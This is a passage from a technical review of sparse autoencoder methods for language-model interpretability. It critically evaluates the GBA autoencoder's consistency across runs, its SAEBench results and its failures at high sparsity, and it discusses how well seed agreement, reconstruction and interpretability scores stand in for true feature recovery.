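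This also limits how many features GBA can have recovered reliably. If two runs each have a latent whose cosine similarity with the same feature is at least 0.975, each latent is within 13 degrees of that feature. The two latents are then within 26 degrees of each other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.9 and they count as a match. If the features are nearly perpendicular, as the theory assumes, no two features can share a match. An average pair of GBA runs can thus have recovered at most about 240 of the same features this accurately. That is far fewer than Qwen's 1,536 dimensions, and superposition implies that the model has more features than dimensions.

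L1 was more consistent than GBA in most comparisons under a stricter test, in which a latent had to have a match in every other run. Chen and colleagues applied this test to the top 0.3% and the top 0.05% of latents (about 200 and 30), ranked either by maximum activation or by a measure of selectivity called the Z-score. With three runs in the June version, L1 was ahead in three of the four cases, and GBA was ahead only among the 30 or so latents with the highest maximum activation. They report the same general pattern with six runs in the ICLR version.

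The L1 penalty itself may explain the L1 autoencoder's lead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the 50 most important latents of a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty recurred across training runs 95% to 100% of the time in every language model tested. In models where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance, the top 50 latents of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders recurred less often than their dictionaries as a whole, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The two Gemma models in the study didn't show this effect.

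One experiment in the same paper supports the idea that the penalty makes runs more consistent. A gated autoencoder, which decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, shared 11% of its top 50 latents between runs on GPT-2. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations raised this to 98% and slightly improved reconstruction, though L0 also rose from 56.8 to 59.9. GBA has no such penalty, so adding a small one might make it more consistent too.

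Chen and colleagues conclude that GBA is on the "Pareto frontier" for reconstruction, sparsity and consistency, meaning that no rival does better on one without doing worse on another. This is defensible, because TopK is less consistent than GBA, and L1, though more consistent in their comparison, reconstructs worse.

### Rare features and individual latents

The Z-score is a latent's highest activation minus its average activation, divided by the standard deviation. It is high when the latent is usually inactive but occasionally activates strongly. On Qwen, GBA latents with higher Z-scores tended to have closer matches in other runs.

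A high Z-score partly reflects a low firing rate. If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, always with the same strength, its Z-score is √((1 − p)/p). That is 3 for a latent that fires on 10% of tokens, about 10 at 1% and about 32 at 0.1%, whether or not the latent stands for one concept.

Chen and colleagues compared GBA with a TopK autoencoder (K = 300) that had a similar reconstruction error. GBA's latents with high Z-scores fired at rates of roughly 0.1% to 10%, while TopK's fired at higher rates. Chen and colleagues conclude that GBA captures rare features better.

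Their definition of the firing rate undermines this comparison. They count a latent as active on every token where its pre-activation is not negative. That is essentially when a GBA latent fires, but a TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is also among the K largest, so its true firing rate may be much lower than the plotted one. Counting activations after the TopK selection would show whether the difference is real.

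The paper also shows two GBA latents. One fires in code just before the token "class". The other fires when Qwen is about to output the name of an operating system, such as "Ubuntu", "Windows" or "macOS". The second is the better example because it responds to a concept rather than a particular word. These two were chosen from 66,000 latents, so they show that GBA can learn interpretable latents but not how often it does.

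### SAEBench on Gemma

The ICLR version adds a comparison with six other types of sparse autoencoder on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. The type labeled "Standard" is a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders enforce sparsity in the ways already described. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested sets of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input on its own.

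At an L0 of 309, GBA scored as follows. Higher is better for everything except absorption.

| Measure | What it measures | GBA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in the activation vectors the reconstruction captures | 0.902 | 0.871 (gated) |
| Absorption | How often a more specific latent takes over from the latent for a word's first letter | 0.0041 | 0.0158 (Matryoshka) |
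| Alive fraction | The share of latents that still fire | 0.970 | 0.918 (gated) |
| Spurious correlation removal | How much a biased classifier improves after removal of the latents for the misleading cue | 0.296 | 0.332 (TopK) |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category | 0.184 | 0.312 (Matryoshka) |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier does with only a few latents | 0.956 | 0.959 (gated) |
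| RAVEL cause | Whether editing latents changes a chosen fact, such as a city's country | 0.694 | 0.749 (gated) |
| RAVEL isolation | Whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged | 0.779 | 0.778 (gated) |
| RAVEL disentanglement | The average of the previous two | 0.737 | 0.764 (gated) |

Chen and colleagues point out that GBA is best on four of the nine measures. Two of those, explained variance and the alive fraction, don't measure interpretability, and GBA's lead on a third, RAVEL isolation, is only 0.001. The main evidence that its latents are more interpretable is therefore the absorption score. GBA is clearly behind the best rival on both probe-based removal tests and on RAVEL cause. Its sparse-probing score is also the lowest of the seven, but the difference hardly matters because the scores range only from 0.956 to 0.959.

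Chen and colleagues took the competing autoencoders' scores from the benchmark instead of training those autoencoders themselves. They describe the comparison as covering L0 values between 300 and 400, but the competing autoencoders range from 305 to 469. This mismatch mostly puts GBA at a disadvantage on explained variance, since more active latents usually improve reconstruction. It could help or hurt GBA on the tests that remove or edit latents.

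GBA's lead over TopK in explained variance on Gemma is surprisingly large. GBA leaves 9.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.1% for TopK, even though TopK has slightly more active latents. In a sparser run, GBA explained as much variance with 133 active latents as TopK did with 334. But on Qwen, where Chen and colleagues trained both methods, the two did equally well. GBA may be better suited to Gemma's residual stream, but the gap could also come from other differences in training. Training TopK on Gemma with the same code as GBA would distinguish between these explanations.

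Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), the benchmark's information page, recommends most of the measures only for comparing autoencoders on the same language model. Chen and colleagues follow this advice, so we can't use the scores on Gemma to judge how interpretable GBA's latents are on Qwen.

Chen and colleagues say the benchmark supports their theoretical claim that GBA reliably recovers monosemantic features, but the scores don't support this directly. The absorption test comes closest because it compares latents with a known property of the text. However, it covers only first letters, and nobody knows whether those are among Gemma's true features.

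### Why the absorption score is low

An autoencoder with no latents for first letters could also get a low absorption score, because there would be nothing to absorb. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues checked how well GBA's latents predict a word's first letter. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant words on which it fires).

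The scores were between about 0.6 and 0.7, and they rose only slightly when the prediction used ten latents instead of one. Chen and colleagues compare this with scores below 0.5 for standard autoencoders in the original study of absorption. So GBA produces latents for first letters, and they seem better than those of earlier autoencoders. But if precision and recall are both 0.65, a latent still misses about a third of the relevant words, and about a third of its activations are wrong. The low absorption score suggests that a more specific latent rarely activates instead in the missed cases.

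On Gemma, GBA's absorption score was about a quarter of Matryoshka's, a better result than GBA's design would suggest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GBA is not guaranteed to separate general features from specific ones. In their example, every input is either a + b or a − b, where a is a general feature that is always present. An autoencoder with one latent along a + b and another along a − b reconstructs every input, and GBA's loss does not favor learning a by itself. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with a. Chen and colleagues expect a Matryoshka autoencoder to do better in this example, because its smallest set of latents has to capture what the inputs have in common.

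One possible reason is that GBA, unlike TopK, doesn't fix the number of latents that can be active at once. In TopK, switching off a general latent when a specific one fires allows another latent to be active in its place. GBA has no such trade-off, so training is less likely to switch the general latent off. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Where GBA breaks down

Chen and colleagues trained GBA at several levels of sparsity on Gemma. The sparsest run had an L0 of 133, and the densest had an L0 of 695:

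| Measure | L0 = 133 | L0 = 309 | L0 = 695 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.926 |
| Absorption | 0.0022 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |
| Alive fraction | 0.723 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.107 | 0.296 | 0.235 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.209 |
| Sparse probing | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.748 |

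At an L0 of 133, GBA still explained more variance than any rival of similar sparsity and had the lowest absorption. But its score for spurious correlation removal fell to 0.107, while the six rivals scored between 0.209 and 0.391. More than a quarter of its latents were dead. Chen and colleagues say in the paper's introduction that GBA keeps 99% of its latents alive, which is true of the densest run but not of this one.

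The dead latents are partly a result of how the researchers reached this L0. They lowered the smallest target to 0.01%, put more latents into the groups with low targets, and reduced the step size for reviving silent latents to 0.0001. At that step size, the silent latent in the earlier example would need about 1,250 updates, instead of 13, to fire again. A target of 0.01% is also hard to enforce accurately, because it amounts to only four activations in a buffer of 40,000 tokens.

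Chen and colleagues suggest that too many latents had very low targets, so the autoencoder missed the features that the spurious-correlation test depends on. This is plausible, but they changed several settings at once, so the experiment can't confirm it. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the score was also lower at an L0 of 695 than at 309. At 695, GBA ranked second to last among the seven methods on this test.

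When GBA was pushed toward greater sparsity, more than half of the latents died and L0 barely fell. The GBA paper argues that an L0 between 100 and 700 covers the range of practical interest, but other researchers often work below that range. Cui and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used K as low as 32, and GBA cannot reliably reach that level of sparsity.

### Causal tests and replication

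In the June version, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that incoherence is hard to verify on real data and that researchers need to examine the learned features more closely. They also planned intervention studies to test whether the latents affect the language model's behavior.

The ICLR version partly fills the second gap, because its RAVEL evaluation edits latents and measures how the model's answers change. But it reports no intervention on the Qwen latents it displays, such as switching off the operating-system latent to see whether Qwen becomes less likely to write "Ubuntu".

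Such a test needs care because the reconstruction is never perfect. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe the problem. If a researcher edits a latent and then replaces the activation vector with the edited reconstruction, the replacement also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In GBA's run with an L0 of 309, that is about 10% of the variance, and losing it could change Gemma's behavior by itself. The remedy is to start from the original vector and change only the edited latent's contribution:

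new activation vector = original vector + (new activation − old activation) × decoder direction.

Even then, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the edited vector might be one that the language model would never produce by itself.

There is no known independent replication of the language-model results, and no other group is known to have used GBA. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, with a cutoff of 12 October 2026. They discuss GBA but cite Chen and colleagues' synthetic results instead of testing the method themselves, and they caution that those results don't rank methods for language. Cost is unlikely to be what prevents replication, because the code is public and each Qwen autoencoder can be trained on a single GPU.

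## Can reconstruction, seed agreement and interpretability scores stand in for recovery?

Nobody can measure recovery in a language model, so researchers check whether separate training runs agree, how much of the activation vectors the autoencoder reconstructs, and how easily people or language models can describe its latents. All of these can look good even when the autoencoder has missed the true features. Agreement is the most useful, because two runs that both recover a unique dictionary must agree on at least one latent per feature. Reconstruction and interpretability scores can be low even when recovery is perfect.

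### How much separate runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of the two runs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

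By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For runs on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs raised the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose made the autoencoder wider or raised K, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at similar sparsity.

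These shares are far above the 0.37% that Chen and colleagues found for GBA on Qwen, but they required a cosine similarity of 0.9 and trained on only 100 million tokens. The amount of data matters a great deal. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. With the same 0.7 rule, the shares of matching latents were:

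| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Even these numbers may overestimate agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both autoencoders (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights. Shared starting weights could raise agreement by themselves, because latents don't always move far from where they start. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions in a JumpReLU autoencoder were still close to their random starting points after 10% of training.

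### Why agreement is not enough

A low share of matching latents doesn't rule out recovery. In Chen and colleagues' synthetic test with 128 features and 8,192 latents, two runs that both recovered every feature would have to agree on only 128 latents, or 1.6%. The number of matches is more informative than the share. Pythia had about 13,800 matches, which is 18 times the model's 768 dimensions and easily enough to allow for superposition, while Qwen had roughly 240, which is too few.

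High seed agreement doesn't establish recovery either, because every run can learn the same wrong features. In the earlier hedging example, every successful run would find the same direction, tilted 17 degrees from the true one.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the same distinction, though they present it as a result about feature recovery. It states that a run on a random sample of the data and a run on all of it will converge to the same latents as the data grow, under four conditions:

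- Both runs minimise the same expected loss.
- The average loss on each data set converges to that expected loss.
- Training gets close to the minimum.
- All minima of the expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to reordering.

None of these conditions involves the true features. The last one requires the loss to have a single best dictionary, whereas the uniqueness theorem for decomposable data concerns the factorisation X = HV. If that best dictionary is distorted, as it is when L0 is too low, two runs that meet these conditions are guaranteed to converge to the same distorted dictionary.

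Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same answer every time on the same data. But it returns at most one direction per dimension, so it can't recover all the features when they outnumber the dimensions. Changing the training data is a harder test. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five different collections of text, and any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The researchers also varied the width, and about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

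These results are better evidence of stable structure than agreement between random seeds, since a distortion caused by one data set or width should change when that data set or width changes. But they don't rule out distortions that the objective produces across all data sets and widths. They also come from embedding models.

Some evidence also suggests that the most consistent training method isn't the best at recovery. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. With about four active latents per input, TopK matched all 22 features at a cosine similarity of 0.9 in every run, and L1 matched 77% on average. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite order for seed agreement on GPT-2. TopK's advantage in recovery isn't general, though, because L1 matched the true directions best in one of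 the *SynthSAEBench* tests, where the amounts of each feature varied widely.

### Reconstruction

In the harder of the two synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the frequencies of the 3,200 features ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. The difference in recovery therefore did not show up in reconstruction.

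In *SynthSAEBench*, reconstruction was actively misleading. The benchmark's 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law, and about two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents because language models probably also have more features than the autoencoders trained on them have latents.

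Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best but reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed well but matched the features poorly. When the experimenters increased interference by packing the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit used the overlap between features to explain more of the variance, but its latents matched the features less well.

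The data contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the autoencoders did. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

### Interpretability and random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of a partly random autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same for the encoder. The third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

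The BatchTopK versions on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, scored as follows:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as well as the fully trained one on automated interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good standard scores don't prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

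The soft-frozen latents aren't fully random, because each can rotate up to 37 degrees from its starting direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8). A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, about 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma's activation space. Such a latent would still fail any reasonable recovery threshold, so the experiment shows that interpretability scores can be high without recovery, but not that the latents are unrelated to the features.

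The interpretability score depends only on when each latent fires, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for this score. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5), so the score does respond to training. Full training was also significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so the claim that they "match" it is too strong.

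Latents that appear in only one run can also be easy to describe. One of Paulo and Belrose's fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. Either the second run missed a real feature or the first found a describable pattern that isn't a real feature, and we can't tell which from the score.

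A latent can also score badly even if it points exactly along its feature. In the earlier example with 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, three quarters of such a latent's activations were on tokens that did not contain its feature. Suppose a test uses 50 tokens on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't. Someone using a perfect description of the feature would correctly predict whether the latent fires on only about 62% of them.

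### Testing the benchmark against known features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested several SAEBench measures on synthetic data, where the true feature directions are known. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and built synthetic versions of three benchmark tasks. He then measured how well each score ranked the autoencoders by their match to the true directions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

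Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the autoencoders were wide enough to learn. But probing accuracy saturates early. With 16 latents per classifier, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The two tests that remove latents did worse. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 when it removed ten latents. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to score lower. Even with ten latents, spurious correlation removal scored an artificial autoencoder with the exact true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Both scores also fell during training on Gemma 2 2B when the tests removed 500 latents.

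GBA's weak results on these two removal tests are therefore poor evidence against it. GBA also trails by 0.055 on RAVEL's cause score, but Chanin estimates that two single evaluations must differ by at least 0.075 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features, because both need real language. He left out the absorption score, GBA's best result, because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

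### A statistical test for individual latents

With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then sees the latents and copies together. If the classifier gives latent j the weight βⱼ and its copy the weight β̃ⱼ, the test statistic is

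Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

A latent with no real connection to the label should lose to its copy as often as it wins. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false. The method selects latents with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

Here q is the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are false.

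Enkhbayar applied this to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M with 32,768 latents, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 latents with the highest average activation and selected 129 at q = 0.1. The rule implies that at most 11 latents had a comparably large negative value.

The guarantee requires copies with the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them as if activations followed a bell curve, which would almost never produce an exact zero. But sparse activations are mostly zero, and one of the selected latents fired on only 5% of the sentences. The 10% limit is therefore approximate at best.

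The method tests whether a latent helps predict sentiment when the classifier already has the other latents, so even with perfect copies it would not test recovery. A latent that mixes two sentiment features could pass, and one that perfectly recovers a feature for dates would probably fail. Enkhbayar is therefore wrong to describe the other 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations, since most of them may have nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked a film.

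### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent whose decoder direction matches a feature doesn't necessarily respond to that feature. Bal tested this for each of the 22 features in the toy network. He found the latent with the most similar decoder direction, fed in examples that contained only that feature, and set the latent's activation to zero. If the latent carried the feature, this should have lowered the network's output for that feature. He called a latent causally inert if it never fired on those examples, so that removing it changed nothing.

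The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.9 were inert. This is misleading, because the 77% is 17 of all 22 features in a deliberately poor autoencoder, and the text identifies only one of those 17 as passing the threshold. The later, reproducible run gives more useful figures:

| | TopK, K = 4 | TopK, K = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched at 0.9, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
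| Matched but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

Bal attributes the difference between the runs to numerical details of training. That explanation seems insufficient, because the share matched with K = 13 rose from an average of 11% to 82%, and the standard deviation across seeds had been only 6 percentage points.

All five inert latents have the same explanation. The toy network stored some features as pairs of opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one latent for each pair. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so the latent counted as a match for both features even though it could fire for only one. Chen and colleagues' definition of recovery uses the sign, and their incoherence condition excludes opposite features, so none of the five would count as recovered. The problem still matters for anyone who uses unsigned similarity, as *SynthSAEBench* does.

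Competition between latents can also keep one from firing. In the first run, a latent had a similarity of 0.92 with its feature but never fired for it, which Bal attributes to TopK repeatedly selecting other latents.

An inert latent can still be useful for steering. When Bal forced the shared latents to take negative values, the missing features appeared in the output with little effect on the other features. But monitoring those latents would not reveal the missing features, because the latents never fire when the features are present.

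Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. He wrote eight positive and eight negative prompts for each of 83 concepts and estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the two sets' average activation vectors. Only seven concepts had a match even at a threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven (14%) was inert. Seven matches are too few to give a reliable rate. The other 76 concepts may have gone unmatched because the autoencoder lacks features for them, but also because sixteen prompts give only a very rough estimate of a direction.

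### Planting known features in real activations

A more direct test would add artificial features to real activation vectors. None of these studies does this, but it would need little beyond existing tools. An experimenter could record activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, choose 1,000 random directions, and add each one to the vectors of a chosen set of tokens before training the autoencoder. The experimenter would then know the directions, frequencies and co-occurrences of the planted features.

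Such an experiment could test the resonance rule for firing rates. For a feature planted in 0.1% of tokens, the rule gives suitable firing rates of about 0.1% to 3%. Single-group training should therefore find the feature with a target of 1%, but not with 0.01% or 30%. The experimenter would also have to record the latents' actual firing rates, because the target only sets an upper limit on them.

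It could also test the limit on co-occurrence. Under superposition, Gemma has more than 2,304 features at this layer, so Chen and colleagues' threshold of 1/√n is below 2.1%. Peng and colleagues' theorem allows far more co-occurrence. Planting pairs that occur together 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% of the time would show how often features can co-occur in practice before training fails to recover them. Planting pairs in which one feature never occurs without the other would test for absorption.

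It also matters where the experimenter plants the features. Planting them at random tokens is the easy case, because they are independent of everything the model represents. Planting a feature only in sentences about rivers would correlate it with real features and give it a meaning that an automated description could find.

The same experiment would also test how well the substitute measures track recovery. For every planted feature, the experimenter could check whether separate runs agree on it and whether its latent gets a good interpretability score. Reconstruction error would probably reveal very little about recovery. If a planted feature is a tenth as long as the activation vector and occurs in 0.1% of tokens, missing it entirely adds only about 0.001% of the total squared length to the error.

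A failure to recover planted features would be more informative than a success. Planted features are linear by construction and the language model doesn't use them, so an autoencoder that finds them might still miss the model's own features, which may be weaker, more similar to one another or not single directions. But if an autoencoder misses planted features at realistic strengths and frequencies, we would have little reason to trust it to recover features that nobody can check.
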